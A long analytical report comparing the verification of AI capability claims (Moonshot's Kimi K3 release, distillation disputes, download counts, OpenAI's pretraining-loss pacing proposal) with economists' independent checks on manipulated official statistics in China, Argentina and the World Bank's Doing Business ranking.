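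In a September 2025 article on R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek also put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000 and disclosed that it had used A100 chips in preparatory experiments on a smaller model. R1's parameters had been public for eight months by then, but no test of them could have revealed either fact.

Nvidia lost 18 percent of its market value, or $589 billion, on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download. It regained part of the loss the next day. Investors seem to have been reacting largely to how few chips DeepSeek appeared to have used, which no one could confirm by downloading the model.

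### Kimi K3 before and after the download

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presented K3 as an open model on 16 July, when only Moonshot could run it. Axios pointed out that developers could not yet inspect or modify the model, and that early benchmarks might overstate its reliability. Many people drew conclusions before the parameters were released. Axios itself ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead" on 17 July. Ryan Fedasiuk's estimate that China was only weeks behind appeared in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce. By 20 July, a week before the parameters were due, Shen (2026) was reporting such estimates to readers in Hong Kong in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*.

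Some independent evidence was already available. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported on 21 July that K3 placed second on a private test of office work, 31 points behind Fable 5. It also reported that K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8, drawbacks that the ranking does not show. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 solved only about 39 percent of the problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*.

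Artificial Analysis had to rely on Moonshot's service at that point, so it could not be sure that the public would get the same model. With Meta's Llama 4, the tested and released models had differed. A tester can now put the same questions to Moonshot's service and to the downloaded file, and a large difference in scores would be a warning sign.

The hosting arrangement also limited the official test of K3 to a selection of hacking tasks. By contrast, CAISI had tested Moonshot's K2 Thinking, which was open-weight from the start, on hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics.

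Moonshot released K3's weights as promised, which confirmed that the model existed, had the structure Moonshot had described, and could be run by other companies. The release did much less to establish how far behind K3 was. Nobody appears to have published a full rerun of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks on the downloaded model. Moonshot's technical report added results on nearly 20 internal test sets, but outsiders can't repeat those without the questions. Mozilla's September estimate of a four-month lag for Chinese open-weight models fell within the range analysts had already given in July. This is not very surprising, because few people had accused Moonshot of inventing its scores. They disagreed about which tests mattered, which access to the weights does not resolve.

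Moonshot repeated the sequence in the autumn. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that the company had announced an improved version on 23 October and promised to release the weights on 4 November. The interval benefits a commercial company, which is the only seller while interest is highest. But officials face the most excited commentary when they are least able to check it. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) described the model in December as one of the strongest open-weight systems, but 11 to 12 points behind the best closed ones on Artificial Analysis' index.

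### Why the parameters cannot settle the distillation dispute

Distillation does not change what a published model can do. Even if K3 learned to program partly from Claude's answers, it programs just as well and poses the same danger to a government worried about attacks on its networks. But it does matter to a government that wants to know how Chinese laboratories would do without American models. Two laboratories could publish equally good models, one trained independently and the other with a rival's help. If the rival then blocked both laboratories from using its models, only the second would slow down.

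The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 in particular, but Moonshot had little time to do so. Fable 5 came out 37 days before K3, by scaling01's count, and Anthropic withdrew it from 12 June to 1 July, so the public could use it for only about 18 of those days. Fable's answers can't have shaped most of K3's training in that time. Moonshot could still have collected answers quickly and used them in the last stage of training, or it could have copied older Claude models for longer.

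Interconnects concluded from K3's quality that distillation had contributed relatively little, if anything. Mowshowitz called the model "somewhat distilled" and thought Moonshot was closer to the US frontier in the later stages of training than in pretraining. Distillation would produce this pattern, because a rival model's answers help mostly in the later stages, but so would a shortage of chips for pretraining.

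Testers can find only hints of copying in the published weights. A model that calls itself Claude may have been deliberately trained on Claude's answers, or its training data may have included web pages where people had posted them. Stronger evidence would have to come from Moonshot's training data or Anthropic's account records, and neither is public. If American companies blocked large-scale copying and the next few Chinese releases lagged by the same amount as before, that would suggest copying had never mattered much.

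Moonshot's claim that K3 turns computing power into ability 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did is similarly uncertain. Checking it would mean training models with both the K2 and K3 methods, which would be very expensive. The released weights also don't show whether Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, as a White House official alleged.

### What download counts measure

Open-weight releases have produced their own indicator, the number of downloads. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face and found that Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025.

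| Developers' region | Total downloads, March 2025 | Total downloads, March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Without it, China's total would be about 208 million, less than a third of the American total. The popular Qwen models are also mostly small. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of all the downloads, while K3 has 2.8 trillion. High download counts mean that many people find a model convenient, but they are a poor guide to how close its developer is to the frontier.

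Downloads would also be very easy to inflate, because Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including automatic ones. Lambert and Brand blame spam for a June 2024 spike in their count of modified models. Downloads can also understate use, since a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds only one to the total. But the trend also appears on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, where the Chinese share of open-model use rose from 2.8 percent to over 70 percent in 14 months. Lambert campaigns for more American open models, and a Chinese lead helps his argument, but anyone can check Hugging Face's current totals.

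The report also compares the quality of open-weight models on Arena, where the best Chinese model overtook the best American one in December 2024 with DeepSeek's release of V3. This compares China's best models with those that American companies were willing to release openly. An official who mistook this for the overall gap would conclude that China had been ahead for two years.

American companies have since released more open-weight models. OpenAI's two models of August 2025 had 79 million downloads by the following March, compared with 118 million for all of DeepSeek's models since July and about 31 million for Nvidia's. Lambert and Brand also compared each model with the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. After six months, the larger OpenAI model had 20 times as many downloads as this benchmark, which DeepSeek V3.2 never reached. American open models found users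 quickly, but they reveal little about how capable the best American models are, because OpenAI keeps its strongest models closed.

### If Chinese laboratories stopped publishing

It has been unclear for some time whether Chinese laboratories will keep publishing their best models, and Alibaba used to keep its largest ones closed. In July 2026 the laboratories seemed to be moving towards more openness. Within days of K3's launch, Alibaba announced Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and promised to publish it. Xi Jinping committed China to open-source AI in a speech at the World AI Conference the same week. This tied his hands a little, in Fearon's sense, because a retreat would now be noticeable, although he could justify one on safety grounds. K3's licence shows that a company can restrict the commercial use of a model while still publishing it.

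The meaning of silence depends on what a laboratory normally does. Suppose that one that usually publishes keeps back 10 percent of its models for ordinary reasons, but 60 percent of those that its government considers dangerous. If an observer thought there was a 5 percent chance that the next model was dangerous, its absence should raise the estimate to

0.05 × 0.6 / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24 percent.

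An American laboratory that never publishes its best models would leave the estimate at 5 percent. The percentages are invented, but a change in a laboratory's usual practice is more informative than habitual secrecy.

A halt in Chinese open-weight releases would be hard to interpret. Interconnects took the continued releases as a sign that Beijing saw no serious danger in current models, so a halt might mean that Beijing had found one. A laboratory might also stop because it had enough customers to charge everyone, or because its latest model was disappointing. If the laboratory kept selling access, testers could distinguish between some of these explanations.

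If Chinese developers delayed or stopped releasing open-weight models, the lag measured from those models would grow even though the developers had lost no ability. Officials in Washington could easily take the longer lag as proof that export controls were working.

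## Manipulated official statistics and the independent checks on them

Economists have spent decades checking official figures they suspected governments had altered. Where they can, they use an independent proxy, a second measure of the same thing taken from data the government does not control. Such checks have revealed much in work on growth, inflation and national income, but a scandal at the World Bank shows that they can also miss problems.

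### China's growth figures

Local governments collect most of the data behind China's gross domestic product (GDP). Local officials have a reason to exaggerate because their superiors reward them for meeting growth targets. In January 2017, the governor of Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, admitted that governments there had fabricated fiscal figures from 2011 to 2014.

Ten years earlier, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, had shown that he did not trust such figures. In 2007, when he was Liaoning's Communist Party secretary, he told the US ambassador that he preferred to judge the province's economy by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending, according to Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the New York Federal Reserve. After the remark leaked, analysts combined the three measures into a "Li Keqiang index" for the whole country.

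A national figure can be accurate even when the local figures behind it are false. China's National Bureau of Statistics knows that local governments exaggerate and adjusts their numbers downwards. Local GDP figures added up to 5 or 6 percent more than the national total between 2003 and 2016, according to NBER's *Official Statistics Overstate China's Growth Rate*. The dispute is over whether the bureau subtracts enough.

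Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, concluded that China's statistics bureau adequately corrected inflated local figures until 2008 but not afterwards. They re-estimated the output of factories and shops from value-added tax receipts, which are harder to invent because someone has to pay the tax. They also used several local indicators that officials had less reason to falsify. By their estimate, growth from 2008 to 2016 was 1.7 percentage points a year lower than reported. If official growth averaged 8 percent, true growth would have been 6.3 percent, and after eight years the economy would have been 88 percent of its reported size ((1.063/1.08)⁸ = 0.88).

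Fernald, Hsu and Spiegel (2015), in *Is China Fudging its Figures?*, used data from outside China and reached a more favourable conclusion. A growing economy usually imports more, and other countries record what they export to China. They tested how well Chinese indicators tracked those exports from 2000 to 2014 and found that GDP became much more informative after 2008. An index of electricity, rail freight, raw materials and retail sales tracked the exports even better than GDP did. A later version, *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019), used eight indicators and again found that Chinese statistics had broadly become more reliable.

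These results can be reconciled with Chen and colleagues' finding that the problem got worse after 2008, because the two groups measured different things. Fernald and his co-authors tested whether official GDP rises and falls at the right times. If true growth were 6, 8 and 5 percent in three successive years and the government reported 7.7, 9.7 and 6.7, the reported figures would follow the true ones perfectly, although each would be 1.7 points too high. Official growth figures could therefore have become a better guide to booms and slowdowns while also becoming more exaggerated.

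Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, disagree with Chen and colleagues more directly. They examined the suspicion that China had hidden a slump in 2015, when its stock market crashed but official growth slipped only from 7.2 to 6.8 percent. The Li Keqiang index looked much worse than that, but its reading depends on how much each of its three parts counts. With invented figures for a year in which heavy industry is weak:

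| | Growth | Weight in index A | Weight in index B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 1% | 40% | 20% |
| Rail freight | −10% | 25% | 10% |
| Bank lending | 14% | 35% | 70% |
| Growth of the index | | 2.8% | 9.0% |

Anyone free to pick the weights could thus report either a slump or a boom. Clark and colleagues chose theirs by checking each indicator against satellite measurements of light at night. They explained in VoxEU's *Measuring and mis-measuring Chinese growth* that errors in the satellite data are unrelated to errors in the Chinese series, so an indicator that moves closely with the lights across China's provinces is probably following real growth and deserves more weight. With these weights, the indicators gave no sign of a collapse in 2015 and were consistent with growth above the official rate.

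That result is also uncertain, because weights that fitted the past may not fit a changed economy, and bank lending can also grow because banks are keeping failing companies alive. The evidence is strong that Chinese local governments exaggerated their figures, but economists who all used independent data still disagree about whether official national growth figures were too high by nearly two percentage points, about right or too low.

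China's statistics bureau has also withheld a figure, the youth unemployment rate. It stopped publishing the rate in August 2023, after a record 21.3 percent in June, and said it needed to improve the method. In January 2024 it introduced a new series that excluded students and put the December rate at 14.9 percent. Excluding students can be defended, since a student looking for evening work is in a different position from a graduate without a job. But the timing invited suspicion, and the new series could not show whether unemployment had fallen since the summer. Because the bureau had published the rate every month, the decision to stop suggested bad news, as it would if an AI laboratory that normally releases its models withheld one.

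### Night lights and autocracies

Satellites can also help detect exaggeration across many countries at once. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported growth with growth in night-time light. Richer places generally use more light, and a government cannot easily alter what an American weather satellite records. His data cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and include Freedom House's yearly ratings of how free each country was.

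Light does not measure a country's growth rate directly, so Martinez compared how much growth democracies and autocracies reported for the same increase in light. Suppose that light grows by 10 percent in a democracy and in an autocracy, and that the true economic growth in both is 3 percent. If the democracy reports 3 percent and the autocracy 4.05, the autocracy has inflated its growth by a factor of 1.35. Martinez estimated an average overstatement of about this size. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* gives the example of a true rate of 2 percent being reported as 2.7.

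The calculation assumes that a given amount of real growth produces as much extra light in an autocracy as in a democracy. If autocracies grew through industries that need little light, they would appear to exaggerate their growth even if they reported it honestly. Martinez found that the gap between autocracies and democracies remained after he accounted for many differences between countries. His earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), lists economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the capacity of statistical offices among them.

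Two further patterns are harder to explain without manipulation. The gap was wider when governments had more to gain, such as before elections and in years of low growth. It also appeared only in some parts of GDP. Martinez said in the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance* that autocracies did not inflate their trade figures, which their trading partners can check. The excess was in public investment and government consumption, for which nobody else keeps records.

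Martinez's estimate is an average across autocracies, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. It is a reason to examine an autocracy's figures closely, but it is not suitable for correcting them. Dividing China's reported growth of about 7 percent by 1.35 gives 5.2 percent, and the difference of 1.8 points is close to the 1.7 that Chen and colleagues found. But Clark and colleagues used night lights within China and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

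### Argentina's inflation, 2007 to 2015

Inflation in Argentina passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took over the statistics office, INDEC, and fired the staff responsible for the consumer price index. Cavallo's *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (2021) adds that officials had earlier tried to find out which shops INDEC sampled. A government that knows which shops are sampled can press just those shops to hold their prices down, which lowers the index without lowering inflation. Statistical offices keep the list secret for much the same reason that AI evaluators keep held-out questions from developers.

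The economist Alberto Cavallo, then a doctoral student at Harvard, measured prices without INDEC by using software to copy them every day from supermarket websites, which can be done from another country. In *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) analysed prices collected from October 2007 to March 2011 at the largest supermarket in Argentina and at one in each of four other countries. The software recorded about 20,000 products per shop.

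Cavallo first averaged the price changes within each category of goods, using a geometric mean. If the price of one brand of milk rises by 4 percent and another by 1 percent, the price of milk rises by √(1.04 × 1.01) − 1 = 2.5 percent. He then combined the categories into an index using the official index's weights. If food has a weight of 30 and rises by 2.5 percent, and household goods have a weight of 10 and rise by 1 percent, the index rises by (30 × 2.5 + 10 × 1)/40 = 2.1 percent. Because his index and the official figures used the same weights and covered the same categories, a large difference between them had to come from the prices.

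In the other four countries, online and official inflation were nearly the same on average, which suggests that prices from one supermarket's website could stand in for a national survey.

| Country | Average yearly inflation, online | Official | Official as a share of online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% | 106% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% | 107% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% | 42% |

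Between October 2007 and March 2011, the Argentine online price index more than doubled, while the official index rose by 35 percent. Cavallo then checked whether something other than manipulation could explain the gap. Prices at a second supermarket, which sold only online to richer customers, also rose much faster than INDEC reported, as did prices of the 597 products that had been under price controls. He also priced the basket of 45 basic foods that INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty, following its published method exactly. The basket's price rose by 91 percent online and 31 percent in the official data.

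The official series still rose and fell in step with online inflation. When Cavallo took a third of the online inflation rate each day, the resulting index closely resembled INDEC's. He suspected that a few people were changing the totals at the end of the process, which is simpler than falsifying thousands of prices. But the official figures missed at least one large shock. In March 2008, farmers striking over export taxes blocked roads, and basic foods ran short. Online prices for these foods jumped, while the official cost of the same basket barely moved.

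The false index also distorted the statistics that depended on it. Cavallo estimated that 25.9 percent of Argentines were poor, against 9.9 percent in the official count. Adjusting for inflation with the online index lowers GDP growth in the year to March 2011 from about 10 percent to 0.5 percent. The government had admitted to higher inflation in the GDP deflator, the price index used to remove inflation from GDP, than in the consumer index. Otherwise reported growth would have been too high to believe, and the press rarely followed the deflator.

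Economists have suggested financial motives, since lower official inflation reduced the interest on some government bonds. Cavallo thought these savings were negligible compared with the harm. He thought it more likely that the government had tried to hide what it believed was a brief rise in prices, and then found it harder each year to admit the lie.

Other evidence agreed with the online index. Expected inflation in surveys had reached 30 percent by the end of 2007, and some provinces published higher rates than INDEC did. The government dismissed such figures as based on small samples, and in February 2011 it sent several of the economists producing them letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail. Most stopped publishing, and seven provinces later gave up their own estimates. Cavallo and Rigobon (2016) explain in *The Billion Prices Project* that Cavallo's website continued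 because he could collect the prices from abroad.

Cavallo and his co-author Roberto Rigobon founded a company in 2011 that sells online price indexes, so they profit when people distrust official ones. But the same method had supported the official figures of four other governments, including Venezuela's.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose members must supply it with accurate data, acted slowly. It found Argentina in breach in July 2011, four and a half years after the takeover of the country's statistics agency, INDEC. The IMF (2013) issued a declaration of censure in February 2013 and demanded corrections by September. The manipulation lasted until a new government took office in December 2015. The IMF (2016) lifted the censure in November 2016.

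The courts took longer to act. MercoPress' *Former CFK Trade Secretary handed down 3-yr sentence* (2024) reported that a court had found Guillermo Moreno, the former domestic trade secretary, guilty of rigging INDEC's data in 2006 and 2007. Moreno claimed the ruling had confirmed that the statistics were correct. La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos* reported that an appeal court had upheld the conviction, though the sentence is suspended.

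Argentines still remember the past manipulation of their official statistics. In February 2026 the government postponed a new price index that would have replaced one based on what people bought in 2004. The economy minister acknowledged that INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned over the delay (Reuters, *In Argentina, inflation data dispute kindles fears of political meddling*, 2026). The new index would have given more weight to utility bills, which were rising quickly. Debre (2026), in *Argentina’s 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say*, reported that share prices fell by several percent that week. Some of the suspicion lifted when INDEC announced monthly inflation of 2.9 percent, more than most private forecasters had expected. A consultant told Debre that a figure of 2 percent would not have been credible, which suggests that people may believe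 even an honest agency only when it reports bad news.

### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

Argentina's government falsified one of its own figures. *Doing Business* was a yearly World Bank report that ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and in that case the pressure fell on the Bank, which did the measuring. Governments cared about their rank because investors noticed it, and their rank mattered to the Bank's managers because governments own the Bank and pay for its advice.

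The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the World Bank's board, reading 80,000 documents and interviewing more than three dozen people. Its report, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), found that China's rank became a problem in 2017, while the Bank was asking its members for more capital. China had ranked 78th, and its officials complained that this ignored their reforms. The investigators saw nothing improper in such complaints. The draft of the next edition ranked China lower, at 85th, because countries with similar scores had improved faster.

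Managers then considered several ways to raise China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked about adding Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. According to the investigators, the chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. Staff next considered counting only the higher-scoring of Beijing and Shanghai, but the same rule would have lifted other countries too.

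In the end a small group looked for scores that were open to "reasonable question" and could be changed without affecting other countries, and they changed three. One change gave China more credit for a law on secured lending, about which experts disagreed. China's total rose by less than one point, enough to move it up seven places, back to 78th. Each change could be defended by itself, but the group had chosen them because they produced the desired rank.

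The 2020 edition had different irregularities. Simeon Djankov, a founder of the ranking who was by then managing it, wanted Jordan removed from the top of the list of most improved countries. A check confirmed Jordan's data, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to do better in the ranking. The investigators also found that Djankov had three Azerbaijani reforms excluded, although staff had verified most of the country's data. He defended that decision by saying he distrusted the country's government.

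All three senior figures denied wrongdoing over China. Kim said his aides might have mistaken his wish to know the rank for an instruction to improve it. Djankov denied any part in revising the 2018 report, but the investigators had an email in which he praised the changes and approved publication. Georgieva, by then head of the IMF, said she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board reviewed the matter and said the evidence "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly (Kurtenbach, 2021, *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated*).

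The board's verdict concerned only Georgieva's conduct, and the Bank had already accepted that the data were wrong. In December 2020 it put China back in 85th place, removed Saudi Arabia as top improver and moved Azerbaijan into the ten most improved, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The World Bank (2021) ended the report on 16 September 2021.

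An independent proxy would almost certainly have missed a change of less than one point. Staff exposed it by complaining internally in June 2020, and investigators could reconstruct it from emails, drafts and building entry records. Many staff had kept quiet until Djankov left because they feared for their jobs. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had justified his earlier concern about how easily country rankings could be manipulated.

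### When a country gains by looking poor

Governments can benefit from understating national income, because donors reserve their cheapest loans and grants for the poorest countries and identify those countries partly by gross national income (GNI) per person. In *Does it pay to be poor?*, Kerner, Jerven and Beatty (2017) asked whether governments that depend on aid underreport income to keep their aid.

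A government can understate its GDP without inventing any figures. National accounts are based on the structure of the economy in a base year, so they may miss new industries such as mobile phones until the statistics office updates that year. When Ghana updated its base year in 2010, its measured GDP rose by about 60 percent. A government that would lose aid by crossing an income threshold has little reason to hurry such an update. But many poor countries also lack the money and staff for one, so an old base year is weak evidence that a government is understating GDP on purpose.

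One way to look for under-reporting is to count countries just above and just below the threshold. Suppose 40 yearly estimates, each from a different country, fall within a narrow band around it. If nobody is adjusting the figures, about 20 should fall on each side, and the chance of 27 or more falling below is about 2 percent. A cluster below the threshold would not show which countries had under-reported. It could also arise from accurate figures if losing aid slowed growth and kept countries near the threshold.

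Martinez's night-lights data offer some further support. In the draft of his study, autocracies overstated their economies more after they became ineligible for foreign aid. That fits governments that held down their reported income while a higher figure would have cost them aid, and stopped once it no longer would. A country might therefore look too poor in one decade and too rich in the next, even though its statistics office used the same methods throughout.

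### What made the checks work, and how they failed

The successful checks used data that the government could not easily alter: satellite images, other countries' customs records, and online prices collected from abroad. Electricity and rail freight figures are easier to manipulate because Chinese state companies report them. Once Li's preference for these indicators became known, local officials also had a reason to raise them, an example of Goodhart's law. Argentina's government could not change supermarket websites, but it silenced nearly everyone inside the country who published a rival inflation figure.

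It also helped to know how large a proxy's errors were. Cavallo could call Argentina's gap of almost 12 percentage points suspicious because the gaps in Chile and Venezuela were 2 points or less. Without that comparison, Argentina's government could have blamed the gap on the use of online prices.

Using several proxies reduces the error, but only if they go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three proxies for growth has a typical error of 3 percentage points. If the errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of 3/√3 = 1.7 points. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, as might happen when electricity and freight both depend on heavy industry, it is

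3 × √((1 + 2 × 0.5)/3) = 2.4 points.

Chen and colleagues estimated an overstatement of 1.7 points for China, which is as large as the error in a single year's data, so one year's data could not reveal it. Averaging over eight years would cut the error to 0.6 points, enough to detect the overstatement, provided that the errors changed from year to year. A persistent error, such as one caused by a steady shift from factories to services, would not average out. This is one reason economists still disagree about China's figures, while hardly anyone defends Argentina's old inflation figures.

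A good proxy can also become less reliable as the economy changes. Rail freight is a better indicator of economic activity in a country that mines coal and makes steel than in one that sells insurance and software. Supermarket prices tracked inflation well in Argentina in 2008, but they would miss much of the inflation of 2026, when rents and utility bills were rising quickly. Cavallo and Rigobon acknowledge that their data leave out most services.

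### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI indicators share several of these problems. The choice of weights matters as much in CAISI's scoring, where it must decide how much mathematics counts relative to hacking, as it does in a Li Keqiang index. A developer's scores could rise in step with independent ones yet always be 5 points too high, just as INDEC's inflation rate rose and fell with the true one. Like the *Doing Business* team, CAISI works for people with a stake in its results, and they reportedly stopped it from publishing for a time in 2026.

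A litre of milk in 2011 was much the same as one in 2007, so Cavallo could follow a single basket of goods for three and a half years, while the gap with official figures grew too large to explain away. AI benchmarks seldom last that long. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, and CAISI changed some of its tests between two evaluations a few months apart. A small, steady exaggeration would therefore be hard to detect before the test went out of use.

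Inflation also has an agreed definition, and Cavallo used INDEC's own weights and categories, so the two could not both be right about the price of the same 45 foods. There is no such agreement on what a measure of AI ability should include. If one evaluator puts a Chinese model two months behind and another puts it eight months behind, both may be right about the skills they tested.

Private companies produce most AI results, and no treaty obliges them to report accurately. Even when a government did have such an obligation, the IMF took six years to formally censure it. Companies face some checks that governments do not, since customers can leave and investors can sue, but neither group is mainly concerned with whether a foreign ministry estimates the lag correctly.

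In one respect, AI is much easier to check than an economy. Outsiders can rerun tests on an open-weight model and hardly need a proxy for it, whereas nobody can go back and collect accurate official statistics for Argentina in 2008. For models that companies keep private, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, as economists do, and the companies control much of that evidence.

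## Pretraining loss as a proposed limit on AI development

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' pretraining loss, which outsiders could not have collected themselves. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. OpenAI also proposed that AI developers use it to limit their own progress. No developer has yet accepted such a limit, so companies have had little reason to distort their figures, but critics have already worked out how they could.

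### How the measure works

In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge amount of text to assign a probability to every possible next token, or piece of text. To measure the loss, testers take text that was not in the training data and find the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, reverse its sign and average the results.

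Suppose a tester scores the last four words of the test text "It was wet all day, but now the rain has stopped". The probabilities are invented.

| Actual next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| rain | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| has | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| stopped | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is 3.22/4 = 0.805. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, e^0.805 = 2.24, so the model was on average as uncertain as if 2.24 tokens had been equally likely. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. No model can reach that on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and nobody knows exactly how much.

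OpenAI uses its own internal code as the test text, because code that has never left the company can't have entered the training data through the web. The measure has long had a special status there. *GPT 4.5* quotes one researcher as saying staff joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November that modern AI mostly draws on the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text. If so, pretraining loss should track the growth of general ability better than any list of tasks. He proposed that developers use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. Six companies had agreed in September's White House accord to meet regularly to establish such standards, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump,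 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Pachocki expects models to gain further "transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects the main ways of checking a model's behaviour to get worse, including reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity "and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Further limits would follow.

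OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the oldest of them, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The change looks small, and an observer could not have predicted from the losses alone that models would begin to solve such problems at 0.76.

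Pachocki acknowledged that the figures gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. OpenAI was disclosing strategically and openly stated its purpose. The disclosure had some effect, since Anthropic published its own record 12 days later.

He also named four weaknesses of the idea, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Laboratories are hard to compare, loss does not measure what a model can do, it does not reflect progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

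### Why the trend steepened

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), researchers at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They reported that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

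The steeper line covers less than a year of releases from one company, and there is a mundane explanation for it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-5.2 hardly improved on GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and this is consistent with a long stall. If gw is right, the decline should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. If AI systems are now speeding up the research, the steep decline could continue. A foreign government that extrapolated the steep line would be assuming, perhaps without noticing, that AI is speeding up the research.

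The shape may also be partly due to measurement error, as the philosopher Toby Ord suspects. Mowshowitz doubted this, but noted that OpenAI admits its test set is small. The company also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. Failing to correct for it could distort comparisons with the oldest models, but the change happened too early to explain a bend in 2026.

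Composite measures of finished models, including the Epoch Capabilities Index, show no matching break. In a note on 5 December, METR suggested that the two trends could differ because some models gain more than others from writing more tokens before they answer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarized the note. METR called the idea a hypothesis and said the note had received less review than its usual reports. For now, an official can find a sudden acceleration in one indicator and steady progress in another over the same months.

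### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called OpenAI's publication a valuable contribution and released Anthropic's own loss curve. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explained that readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels, because each company tests on its own code. A model with a loss of 0.75 at Anthropic might be better or worse than one with the same loss at OpenAI.

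Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps developers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

Pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward it for successful answers. Kaplan supported this with pairs of models that had similar losses but different scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures are in oaoage.

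| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's own index. Outsiders cannot rerun the index, but all seven models have been on public sale, so other evaluators can check the ranking. Pachocki had identified the problem himself and had also asked for limits based on other measurements, which makes the comparison less damaging to his case.

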